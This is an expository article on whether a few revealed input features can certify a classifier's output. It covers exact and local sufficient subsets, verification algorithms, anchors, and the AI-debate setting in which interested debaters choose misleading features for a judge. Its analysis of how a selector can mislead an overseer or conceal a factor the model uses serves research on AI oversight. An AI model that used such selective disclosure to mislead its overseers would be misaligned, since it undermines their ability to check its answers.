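# Can a few revealed input features certify what a classifier is seeing?

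## What a certificate made of features would have to show

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a class, usually with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class. People who want to explain or check a classifier's answer often point to a few parts of the input as evidence. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, 784 in all. Suppose someone claims that a digit is a 5 and shows a judge only four of its pixels, with their true positions and brightness. Irving, Christiano and Amodei built an experiment on this situation in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two programs see the whole digit, claim different classes for it (6 and 5, say) and take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that sees nothing else. The programs cannot fake a pixel, but they can pick the ones most likely to mislead.

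A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a text or a column in a table. The selector chooses which features to reveal, and those features, with their true values, form the revealed subset. The judge is the person or classifier that sees only this subset and decides the class. A revealed subset is a certificate if it is enough for whoever checks it to determine the class. This definition doesn't specify whether "the class" means the one the classifier returns or the one the image really belongs to, and that ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion.

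### Output, true class and reliance

Someone who shows four pixels as evidence of a 5 may mean that the classifier outputs 5 on this image, that the image really is a 5, or that the classifier relies on marks a person would recognise as a 5. Each claim can be true without the others, but all three tend to be true when the classifier is good and the image is clean, so it is easy to confuse them.

A classifier can label an image a 5 even though nobody wrote a 5 and nobody can see one in it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random noise and repeatedly altered it, keeping the changes that raised a digit network's confidence. In fewer than 50 rounds, they had images for every digit that looked like static to people but that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

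The reverse case is more ordinary. The same network misclassified 0.94% of real digits, so its output differed from the recorded class on about 94 of the 10,000 test images. The recorded class is not always the true class either. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people review 100 MNIST test labels that seemed suspicious given a classifier's confidences, and the reviewers rejected 15. The paper's examples of difficult images, from several datasets, include one, probably a badly drawn 5, that the procedure flagged but whose label reviewers upheld.

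A classifier can also output the true class while relying on the wrong feature. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as its best competitors. They scored each pixel's contribution to the answer, and for some horse pictures the scores were concentrated in the lower left corner, on a line of text crediting the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried such a tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari was enough to change the output from "car" to "horse".

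These two classifiers are outdated, but the problem with the horses persists. It is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found it widespread in models that learn without labels, which include the foundation models that many later systems are built on. *Chimera* (2025) tested open models that handle both images and text, looking for correct answers that came from patterns in the question's wording, without help from the picture. It put the effect at about 15%, somewhat less in larger models. Researchers were still building test sets around planted cues of this kind in November 2026, when *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) appeared.

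Reliance can hold without the other two. Suppose a writer means a 6 but leaves the loop open and adds a flat stroke at the top. A classifier correctly outputs 6, with a confidence of 0.50, but gives 5 a confidence of 0.45, based on exactly the strokes in which a person would see a 5. Those revealed strokes show that its confidence in 5 has a sensible basis, but they certify neither the output nor the true class.

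The claim about reliance is the hardest to check because it has two conditions. The answer must depend on the revealed features, and people must be able to see the class in them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it meets the first condition and plausible if it convinces people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but fail to reflect the computation that produced the output. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so tests of faithfulness use proxies, and their results vary with the task and the model. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the word overinterpretation for a confident prediction from features in which people find no sign of the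 class.

### Three ways to treat the hidden features

Most of the mathematics concerns the claim about the output. Even that claim is incomplete until someone says what happens to the hidden features, since a classifier needs a whole input: with four pixels on show, something has to go into the other 780. A classifier with only three features, each either 0 or 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Let

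f = (x1 AND x2) OR x3

and let the input be (1,1,1), for which f = 1. Does revealing feature 1 alone, written {1}, certify that output? Does {3}, or {1,2}?

A completion is any way of filling in the hidden features. The strictest test requires the output to stay the same under every completion. If x3 = 1 is revealed, f is 1 whatever the other features are, so {3} passes. {1,2} also passes, because x1 = x2 = 1 satisfies the AND. {1} fails, because the completion (1,0,0) gives 0. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses "certificate" in this sense, for a set of features that determines the function's value. Such a certificate establishes what the classifier outputs, but not whether that output matches the true class.

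A revealed subset is sufficient if it keeps the output the same under a stated treatment of the hidden features. A sufficient subset is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. {1,2} is minimal here, since neither {1} nor {2} is sufficient alone, but it is not the smallest sufficient subset, because {3} is also sufficient. Blanc and colleagues note that smaller certificates are also more general. Here, {3} covers four of the eight possible inputs and {1,2} covers two.

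A softer test measures the share of completions that keep the output. For {1} the four completions give 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the share is 3/4. This should be compared with the share when nothing is revealed, which is 5/8 because f is 1 on five of the eight inputs. Revealing feature 1 therefore raises the share only from 5/8 to 6/8. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives a general form of the test, which draws the hidden features from a probability distribution and accepts the subset if the output stays the same with probability at least δ. The probability that the output stays the same is the subset's precision for the classifier's class. Setting δ = 1 gives the strict test, provided every completion has a nonzero probability. Anchors, a popular kind of explanation, are rules on a few features with high estimated precision.

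The result can depend on the choice of distribution. If x2 and x3 are each 1 only a tenth of the time, independently, the precision of {1} falls from 0.75 to 0.19. If x2 always equals x1 in real data, the precision rises to 1, because x2 and x3 are never both 0 when x1 is 1. Precision can also drop when the selector reveals more features. For the input (1,0,1), where f is again 1, feature 1 alone has a precision of 3/4, but features 1 and 2 together have a precision of 1/2, because with x2 = 0 the output depends only on x3. Under the strict test, a sufficient subset stays sufficient whatever features are added to it.

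The test that needs the least computation is masking, which replaces every hidden feature with one fixed value, the filler, and runs the classifier once. The sets {3} and {1,2} pass with any filler, while {1} fails if the filler is 0 and passes if it is 1.

| Revealed subset | Every completion | Share of completions | Filler 0 | Filler 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fails | 5/8 | fails | passes |
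| {1} | fails | 3/4 | fails | passes |
| {3} | passes | 1 | passes | passes |
| {1,2} | passes | 1 | passes | passes |

The top row explains the odd result for {1}. A filler of ones yields the output 1 by itself, so a subset that passes under it may have contributed nothing. To guard against this, the masking method in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) returns no subset when the filler alone produces the decision. Their filler is the average value of each feature in the dataset. They preferred it to zeros because zeros disturbed the predictions more, and so seemed to carry information. This is plausible for images of digits, since a zero pixel is blank paper, and blank paper where an 8 would have ink is good evidence against an 8.

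The strict test is rarely practical for images. At 256 levels of brightness, the 780 hidden pixels have 256^780 completions, a number with 1,879 digits. If features vary continuously, there are infinitely many completions, and *MiSS* (2026) notes that no amount of querying the classifier can then establish the property. Algorithms that work from the classifier's internal structure can sometimes prove it. The test can also be relaxed to require a constant output only for hidden values close to the original ones. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) call this robust sufficiency in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They also warn about any test that combines true values with substituted ones. Four real pixels surrounded by filler may resemble nothing in the training data, and a classifier's behaviour on such an image is a poor guide to its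 behaviour on digits.

Passing even the strict test does not establish the other two claims, that the classifier's answer is correct and that the classifier relied on the revealed features. If the true class of (1,1,1) is 0, {3} still passes the test, but the answer it certifies is wrong. As for reliance, a program could compute f by reading x3 first and stopping if it is 1. On this input it would never read x1 or x2, yet {1,2} would still be a minimal sufficient subset.

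### Who chooses the features

So far we have taken the revealed subset as given. In practice, it may be selected at random, by a neutral analyst who wants the right answer, or by a party with an interest in a particular answer. The same true feature can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on how it was selected.

Suppose all eight inputs to f are equally likely, and a judge who knows f sees only that x1 = 1. If the feature was chosen at random, the probability that f = 1 is 3/4, as before. A selector meant to convince the judge that f = 1 would instead reveal x3 whenever x3 = 1, since that guarantees f = 1, and otherwise reveal x1 if x1 = 1. A judge who knows this rule can infer from seeing x1 = 1 that x3 = 0. The value of f then depends only on x2, so the probability that f = 1 is 1/2. A selector meant to convince the judge that f = 0 would reveal a 0 whenever there is one and x1 otherwise.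 It would show x1 = 1 only when the input is (1,1,1), so the probability that f = 1 is 1.

Grünwald and Halpern analyse this effect in general in *Updating Probabilities*. Being told a fact U "may carry more information than just the fact that U is true". Their best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host who knows where the car is opens a door with a goat behind it, and the contestant does better to switch doors. Conditioning on the revealed fact alone gives the right probabilities only if the selector would have been equally likely to reveal it in every situation where it is true. A feature picked at random meets this condition, and so does one fixed in advance by a rule such as "always show x3".

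Even a neutral selector's choice can depend on the hidden values. In some legal systems, a magistrate with no stake in the outcome gathers and presents the evidence, a practice that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) contrasts with leaving the job to opposing parties. An analyst in that position who looks at the whole input and then shows the most telling feature is making such a choice. But a neutral analyst has no reason to conceal the selection rule, and a judge who knows the rule can correct for it. An interested party may well conceal it. If the judge has no idea how the selector chooses, then x1 = 1 is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that f = 1. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* similarly concludes that a Monty Hall contestant who knows nothing about how the host picks between doors has no firm ground for preferring either choice.

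A subset that passes the every-completion test fixes the classifier's output no matter who chose the subset or why. If x3 = 1, for example, then f = 1. Precision doesn't protect against selective choice of features, and neither does a judge's experience with random pixels. Irving and colleagues trained their judge on randomly chosen pixels, then let the two players choose which pixels to reveal.

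This matters for overseeing AI because an overseer may be able to check only a small part of what the system saw. For example, Irving and colleagues imagine asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory of cosmic inflation. The person checking the answer would see a few small regions of the picture, chosen by the systems whose answers are in question.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this arrangement mathematically. Two opponents take turns revealing true features to a judge, who considers only a limited number of them and averages over all the worlds that match the revealed values. The judge ignores who chose the features and why. Shown only x1 = 1, the judge would answer 3/4 in all the cases above, and any correction would have to come from what the opponent reveals next.

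## Subsets proved to fix the classifier's output

For small neural networks, programs can now find subsets that pass the every-completion test and prove that they pass. Write f for the classifier, x for the input and S for the revealed subset. S is exactly sufficient if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S.

In the global version, "every input" includes static, half-erased digits and anything else that fits the format. Most recent work proves only the local version, called robust sufficiency, which usually lets each hidden feature move by at most a stated radius ε from its true value.

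The idea of a minimal sufficient subset is older than neural networks. In logic, a prime implicant of a function on 0/1 features is a combination of feature values that forces the output to be 1, but no longer does if you remove any one of them. A minimal sufficient subset for an input with output 1 is a prime implicant that the input satisfies. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) for prime implicants as explanations, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) for "abductive explanation", the term most of this literature now uses. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation for it. According to *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), Ignatiev and his co-authors were the first to compute such explanations for neural networks, by translating the network into constraints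 and giving those to an automated reasoning program.

Complexity theorists call the size of the smallest sufficient subset the certificate complexity of f at x. The certificate complexity of f is the largest such size over all inputs. For the earlier example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, the certificate complexity is 1 at (1,1,1), because x3 = 1 alone fixes the output. It is 2 at (0,0,0), where a judge has to see x3 = 0 and one of the other zeros. No input needs more than 2 features, so the certificate complexity of f is 2.

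### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient subset S is to start with all the features, which are trivially sufficient, and try removing them one at a time. The deletion algorithm frees a feature and uses a verification program to check whether any allowed values of the free features can change the output while the rest of S stays fixed. If the program proves that none can, the algorithm removes the feature from S permanently. If the program finds values that change the output, the feature stays in S. The algorithm tries each feature once, so an MNIST digit takes 784 checks, one per pixel.

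One pass is enough because S only shrinks. If freeing a feature could change the output while many others were still fixed, the same counterexample works when fewer of them are fixed.

A verification program has to show that none of infinitely many completions changes the classifier's output. The simplest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (0,1,1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. Suppose the first feature can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other two stay at 1. One hidden neuron adds the inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value ranges from 3 to 5. Carrying the ranges of all the hidden neurons forward gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These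 ranges don't overlap, so class 2 wins in every completion and the first feature can be left out of the subset. The second can be left out too, which leaves only the third.

Ranges computed this way are often wider than the true ranges, so an overlap doesn't show whether the classifier's output can change. The program may have to consider the active and inactive cases of each neuron separately to get an exact answer, and the problem is NP-complete in general. If a verifier runs out of time while checking a feature, the safe choice is to keep that feature. The final subset is then still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

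The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. For the input (1,1,1) in the earlier example, starting with x1 gives {3} and starting with x3 gives {1,2}. On MNIST digits, Bassan and colleagues got subsets of 153 pixels on average when they first tried the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, and 231 when they took the pixels in sequence. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2024 on a traffic-sign network, where a better order reduced the average from 529 pixels to 334. As Boumazouza and colleagues point out, this is somewhat circular, because a good order puts the unimportant features first, but people compute the subset to learn which features are unimportant.

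Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass isn't valid, although it would avoid the problem. In the same example, you can free either x1 or x3 alone without changing the output, but freeing both leaves only x2 = 1, which doesn't determine the output.

If changing one feature by itself can flip the output, every sufficient subset must contain that feature, because a subset without it would allow the change. The feature therefore stays in the subset regardless of the order in which features are tested for removal. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses such features to skip queries to the verifier. It does the same with pairs of features that can flip the output together, since every minimal sufficient subset must contain at least one member of each pair.

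### Minimal and smallest subsets

A minimal subset can be far larger than the smallest sufficient one. For example, a function of 784 features might output 1 if feature 1 is on or if all the other 783 are on. When every feature is on, feature 1 alone is sufficient to fix the output. The other 783 together are also sufficient, and they are minimal because removing any one of them breaks the guarantee. If the deletion algorithm tries feature 1 first, it frees that feature and returns the other 783.

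Finding a smallest subset is much harder. The problem is to decide whether there is a subset of at most B features that keeps the output the same for all completions. The "for all" part is the verification problem, which is already hard. The "there is" part adds a search over subsets, and a 784-pixel image has about 10^236 of them. Problems with this structure make up a complexity class called Σ2P. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) credits Barceló and co-authors (2020) with proving that the smallest-subset problem for neural networks is Σ2P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class. Under standard assumptions, even an instant verifier would not make the problem easy, because the number of calls to it could still grow exponentially with the number of features. The deletion algorithm avoids this growth only because it never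 revisits a choice to keep or drop a feature.

Some networks have a structure that makes the search easy. In a neural additive model, each feature goes through its own small network and the model adds up the results. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find smallest subsets for such models by sorting the features. If a model outputs 1 when the total is at least 0, and the total for an input is 5, a subset is sufficient when the allowed values of the hidden features could lower the total by no more than 5. If four features, in sorted order, could lower it by at most 1, 2, 2 and 5, then hiding the first three uses exactly 5, so it is enough to reveal the fourth. The deletion algorithm, if it began with the fourth feature, would use up the whole margin and have to reveal the other three.

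Once the features are sorted by possible loss, a binary search finds the cut-off in a logarithmic number of questions about the full model. On a breast cancer dataset, the resulting subsets averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds, while the deletion algorithm's subsets had about 16 features and took more than ten minutes. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the new subsets were also smaller (5.6 features against 9.5 for the better deletion order) but took 318 seconds instead of 250. Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took seconds and gave smaller subsets, but when they checked them with a verifier, only 31% were sufficient on one dataset and 25% on another.

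Additive models can't represent features that matter only in combination. Refaeli and colleagues prove that once a model allows interactions, even among a small fixed number of features at a time, finding a smallest subset is Σ2P-hard again. They describe two ways around this. One applies when the interactions divide the features into small separate groups. Their program can then treat each group as a unit and still find a smallest subset.

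The other way is a stricter test that fills in the hidden features separately for each part of the model, even if the values conflict. In the paper's example, a hidden feature x2 appears in two parts of the model. If x2 = 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and if x2 = 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so x2 doesn't change the output. But the stricter test also counts the impossible case where both parts contribute −2, so it rejects the subset. Any subset that passes is sufficient, though a smaller one may exist.

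Tests of both methods used nine tabular datasets and let hidden features change by up to 0.1. For models with separate groups, the subsets contained between 2% and 31% of the features on average, and were smaller than the deletion algorithm's on all nine datasets. On HELOC, they contained 21% of the features and took 12 minutes to find, compared with 55% and 50 minutes for the better deletion order. The stricter test gave the smallest subsets on only four datasets. On bicycle rental data, allowing interactions among four features instead of two raised a model's accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930 but made the search much harder to complete.

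### How far the proofs reach for images

Ordinary image classifiers don't have this additive structure, so researchers settle for minimal subsets, mostly locally minimal ones. In recent papers, they try to reduce the computation each verification question takes or to ask fewer questions.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* does the first by shrinking the network. The program merges neurons that behave alike into one neuron whose output is a range wide enough to cover them all. If a subset is sufficient for the reduced network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay in the subset. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The reduced network starts with 10% of the neurons and gains 10% each time. In a simplified example on the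 toy network, merging all three hidden neurons and fixing only the third feature gives ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the check fails. Merging only two of them gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, and this proves that the third feature is sufficient. On real images, the method reduced computing time by 36% to 56%.

*FAME*, by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees features in batches. It computes a bound on how far each feature could close the gap between the winning class and each rival. If the bounds for a batch add up to no more than the gap, all of its features can be freed at once. On a traffic-sign network, this gave subsets of 322 pixels in 7 seconds. VeriX+, the 2024 program by Wu and colleagues, took 185 seconds and gave subsets of 338 pixels, but at that stage only the VeriX+ subsets had a proof of minimality. On another traffic-sign network, VeriX+ found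 smaller subsets than *FAME*, 313 pixels against 333. *FAME* also reports the first subsets of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records which combinations of active and inactive neurons it finds to be impossible while answering one question, then reuses them in later questions. The reuse is valid when the later question fixes more features, because the combinations remain impossible. The verifier found something to reuse for only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images. For those 70, reuse reduced the average subset at the time limit only from 849 pixels to 844.

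| Paper | Network | Hidden pixels can move by | Mean subset size | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | MNIST digits, 1,400 hidden neurons | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | 2 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs, 4.2 million weights | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | 20 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | traffic signs, 600,000 weights | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 | 2.8 hours |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
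| Boumazouza and colleagues | traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 322 | 2.3 minutes |
| Elsaleh and colleagues | traffic signs, convolutional | any amount | 844 | up to a time limit |

The networks and computers differ between papers, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. The sizes in the first three rows come from runs stopped after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. These networks are all tiny by current standards, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

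Only the last row covers global sufficiency. Its network came from Wu and colleagues. Their subsets for a convolutional traffic-sign network averaged 356 pixels when hidden pixels could change by 1%. The images differ, and the time limit probably inflates the figure of 844. Still, much of the apparent conciseness of local subsets seems to come from the small radius.

### Why exact certificates cannot conflict

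Two debaters cannot prove different outputs for the same image x. Suppose one reveals a subset S of x and proves that every completion of S gives the output 5, while the other reveals a subset T of x and proves that every completion of T gives 6. Since x is a completion of both S and T, f(x) would have to be both 5 and 6, but a classifier returns only one class for each input. The argument also works for local certificates, since x is at distance 0 from itself.

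If the classifier outputs 5, no set of revealed features can certify that it outputs 6. A liar can still falsely claim that some subset is sufficient for 6, but a single completion with a different output refutes the claim. The original image is always such a completion, and the judge can check any completion by running the classifier once.

Global certificates satisfy a stronger condition that relates certificates for different inputs. If subset S certifies class 5 for image x and subset T certifies class 6 for image y, then x and y must differ at some pixel in both S and T. Otherwise, a single image could have x's values on S and y's values on T, and the classifier would have to give it both classes.

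Suppose there is even one image that the classifier labels 6 and would still label 6 after any change to any four of its pixels. Then no four pixels, from any image, are globally sufficient for 5. If four pixels were sufficient, copying them onto the 6 would make the classifier output 5, because it would have to label every image containing them 5. But copying them changes at most four pixels of the 6, so the output must still be 6, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any number of pixels, so tolerance of small edits, though a good quality in a classifier, rules out small global certificates.

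### What the judge gains

A certificate proves only what the classifier outputs, so if the classifier mistakes a 6 for a 5, the liar who argues for 5 can produce a certificate and the honest debater who argues for 6 cannot. Wu and colleagues used the VeriX+ program to find subsets that provably fix a small network's output, including for digits it had misclassified and digits altered to deceive it. The proofs for wrong answers were as valid as those for right ones.

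Wrong answers did tend to have larger subsets. For unaltered digits, the average was 399 pixels when the network was wrong and 177 when it was right. A simple classifier that used subset size and the network's confidence could tell right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, in samples where half the answers were wrong. So size is only statistical evidence about the true class, and that evidence might weaken if an interested party searched for unusually small subsets.

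To check a certificate, a judge also needs the classifier in a form that a verification program can read, and some trust in that program, including its numerical tolerances. A judge who has both the classifier and the whole input can run the classifier to see its output. A global certificate is therefore most useful as evidence of the output when part of the input is missing, private or too long to inspect. A certificate would establish the true class if f were the true labelling of images, but nobody has a program for that function.

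A local certificate doesn't help a judge who sees only the revealed subset. The proof covers only completions close to the original hidden values, which this judge doesn't know. The radius can also be very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, a radius of 0.01 lets a hidden pixel change by up to two levels in either direction. At 0.001, the radius used for the CIFAR-10 photographs, a pixel can't change by even one level, so the original is the only 256-level image the proof covers.

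A local subset may therefore be small mainly because the radius is small. When Bassan and colleagues increased the radius for MNIST from 0.007 to 0.012, the average subset grew from 59 pixels to 219. A subset can even be empty. Wu and colleagues trained one digit network to resist deliberate alterations, and for 52% of the digits it classified correctly, changing any or all of the pixels by up to 5% could not alter the output. A selector could reveal no pixels of those images and still have a valid local certificate. Wu and colleagues left such images out of their averages.

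An input can have several valid global certificates, and the selector decides which one the judge sees. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if at least five of nine yes/no factors are favourable, and for one applicant all nine are. Any five factors then form a minimal sufficient subset, which gives 126 possible certificates. Each factor is missing from 56 of them, so the selector can leave out a factor the lender would rather not mention. The certificate would still correctly prove that the model approves the loan, but a judge who saw only that certificate could not tell that the model uses the missing factor.

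## Anchors and subsets that fix the output with high probability

An exact certificate can become very large because of a few rare inputs. Suppose a classifier of images with 784 black-or-white pixels outputs 1 for every image except the 784 that differ from an image x in exactly one pixel. Any sufficient subset for x must contain all 784 pixels, because if one is left out, changing that pixel changes the output. Yet the exceptions are only 784 of the 2^784 possible images, so a test that tolerated even a tiny share of exceptions would accept the empty subset.

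Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explanations that tolerate exceptions. An anchor is a rule made of conditions that the input x meets, such as "the words *not* and *bad* occur" for the review "This movie is not bad". Let D be a distribution over altered versions of x, and let D(z|A) be the same distribution restricted to versions z that meet rule A. Then

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D(z|A)

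coverage(A) = probability that z meets A, for z drawn from D.

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. They prefer the qualifying rule with the largest coverage, because it applies to the most inputs. In the earlier example, f = (x1 AND x2) OR x3 with input (1,1,1) and all eight inputs equally likely, {3} is a better anchor than {1,2}, because both have precision 1 but {3} has twice the coverage. {1} isn't an anchor, since its precision is only 3/4.

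### Finding an anchor by sampling

The search needs only the classifier's outputs. It starts with the empty rule, which every input meets, and forms candidates by adding one condition. To estimate a candidate's precision, the program draws altered inputs that meet the candidate's conditions and counts how often the output stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 draws give the precision of one rule to within a percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features there are. But each round may have hundreds of candidates, most of them poor.

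Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, like finding the best of many slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull tests one altered input, with a reward of 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if not. The procedure keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision. At each step it samples from two candidates, the one with the highest average so far and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than ε above the first's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first candidate's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. The paper uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Before accepting the first candidate as an anchor, the procedure keeps sampling until the bounds place its precision clearly above or below τ.

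A search that follows only one rule can't undo a bad choice, so the final version is a beam search. It keeps the ten best candidates in each round, extends all of them, and returns the anchor with the largest coverage found. Adding a condition never increases coverage, so the program can drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor. The search always ends, because a rule that fixes the whole input has precision 1. The paper's examples took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

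These bounds concern an anchor's precision, and no comparable bound limits its size. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) points out that for some classifiers two features are always enough, but a greedy search returns a large fraction of all the features. This can happen with a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. Fixing either feature alone leaves the output at 50–50, just as fixing an irrelevant feature does. The search therefore picks features at random until it adds x1 or x2, which takes about 260 additions on average for an image with 784 pixels.

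### Can people predict the classifier?

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which gives each feature a weight in a linear approximation of the classifier near the input. They tested both on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students had to predict a classifier's output on new inputs and could answer "I don't know". Two tasks used tables of data, one about income and the other about re-arrest after prison. In the other two, a system answered questions about a picture. Each student used anchors for one table and LIME for the other, and did the same with the two pictures.

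| Explanation seen | Income | Re-arrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% (79.6%) | 83.1% (63.5%) | 61.5% (39.8%) | 68.4% (30.8%) |
| one from LIME | 68.3% (89.2%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 76.3% (54.2%) |
| one anchor | 100.0% (43.1%) | 97.8% (24.6%) | 93.0% (31.9%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

The first figure is the share of the students' predictions that were correct, and the figure in brackets is how often they made one. Anchors mostly helped by showing students when not to answer. They also saved time, with income predictions taking 13 seconds on average with one anchor and 28.5 with one LIME explanation. The advantage in accuracy was less consistent. After a second explanation, accuracy on income was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME.

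This is a small study of 2018 classifiers, and the anchors came from a program with no interest in what the students concluded.

### The sampler decides the score

An anchor's precision depends on the distribution of the hidden features, so its stated precision depends on how the program alters the input. Ribeiro and colleagues alter the input differently for each kind of data.

For tables, the program keeps the anchor's values and copies the other values from a random row of the dataset. In the example f, suppose x2 equals x1 in every real row, while x1 and x3 are independent coin flips. To score {1}, the program sets x1 = 1 and copies x2 and x3 from a random row. In half of those rows x1 was 0, so the copied x2 is 0. The program reports a precision of 3/4, although every real row with x1 = 1 gives the output 1.

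For images, Ribeiro and colleagues divide the picture into patches, keep the anchor's patches and paste another picture over the rest. They admit that the results are bizarre. A network still classified the image as a beagle with over 90% confidence when the dog's face was underwater or attached to a human body. *GANchors* (2019) argues that explanations based on such composites aren't trustworthy, because the composites look like nothing in the data, and proposes sampling the altered images from a generative network.

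For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing words outside the anchor with similar words of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official code instead replaced each of these words with the token "UNK" with probability 1/2 by default. As a result, the anchor can leave out a word the model needs if the review repeats that word often enough. Suppose a model rates a review positive only if both "very" and "good" occur, and the review contains "good" once and "very" four times. If the anchor is just "good", all four copies of "very" disappear with probability 1/16, so the precision is 93.75%, which is too low, and "very" has to be in the anchor too. With a fifth "very", the probability falls to 1/32, the precision rises to 96.9%, and "good" is enough, even though the model still needs "very". Lopardo and colleagues ran the official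 program 100 times on each version of the review and saw this happen, with some random variation.

They also found that when a model is confident, many short rules pass the threshold and the program picks among them more or less at random. For a simple linear model of Yelp reviews, they measured the overlap between each anchor and an equal number of the model's most heavily weighted words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.35 over all positive reviews and 0.80 over those with a confidence below 0.75. So a selector who wants to avoid mentioning a particular word has the most freedom when the model is confident.

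### What 95% promises about one input

Precision describes the population of inputs that the sampler would produce with the revealed features fixed. Whoever computed the anchor already knows the classifier's output for the particular input x. A judge who sees only the revealed features doesn't know it, and can treat a precision of 95% as the probability that x gets the anchor's output only if x came from that population and the choice of features gave no further information about x.

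An interested selector can break the second condition completely. Suppose a classifier takes images with 100 cells. Half of the images have 19 dark cells in random places, and the classifier outputs 5 for them. The other half have one dark cell in a random place, and it outputs 6. A given cell is dark in 19% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the rule "if this cell is dark, the output is 5" has a precision of 95%. But every image has a dark cell, so a selector who wants the judge to answer 5 can always reveal one. Seeing it therefore leaves the judge at 50–50 between 5 and 6.

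The opponent can do the same, because any 14 blank cells form a rule for 6 with a precision just over 95%, and even an image with 19 dark cells has 81 blank ones. Both sides can therefore always present a true rule that meets the threshold. Only exact certificates would show which side is right, since two dark cells prove a 5 and 82 blank cells prove a 6.

Anchors for different outputs can apply to the same input, which the previous section showed is impossible for exact certificates. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because each anchor has high precision and their method for choosing a set of anchors favours ones that overlap little. That is reasonable when a neutral program picks the anchors, but not when someone searches for the exceptions. An anchor's precision measures how often the classifier gives the same output when the anchor applies, not how often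 that output is correct.

### Checks against exact methods

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested anchors for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated the model into logical constraints and used a reasoning program to look for combinations of feature values that met the anchor but received a different output. When the program found one, they repaired the anchor until every input that met it received the same output.

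| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Mean features in anchor | Mean features in exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
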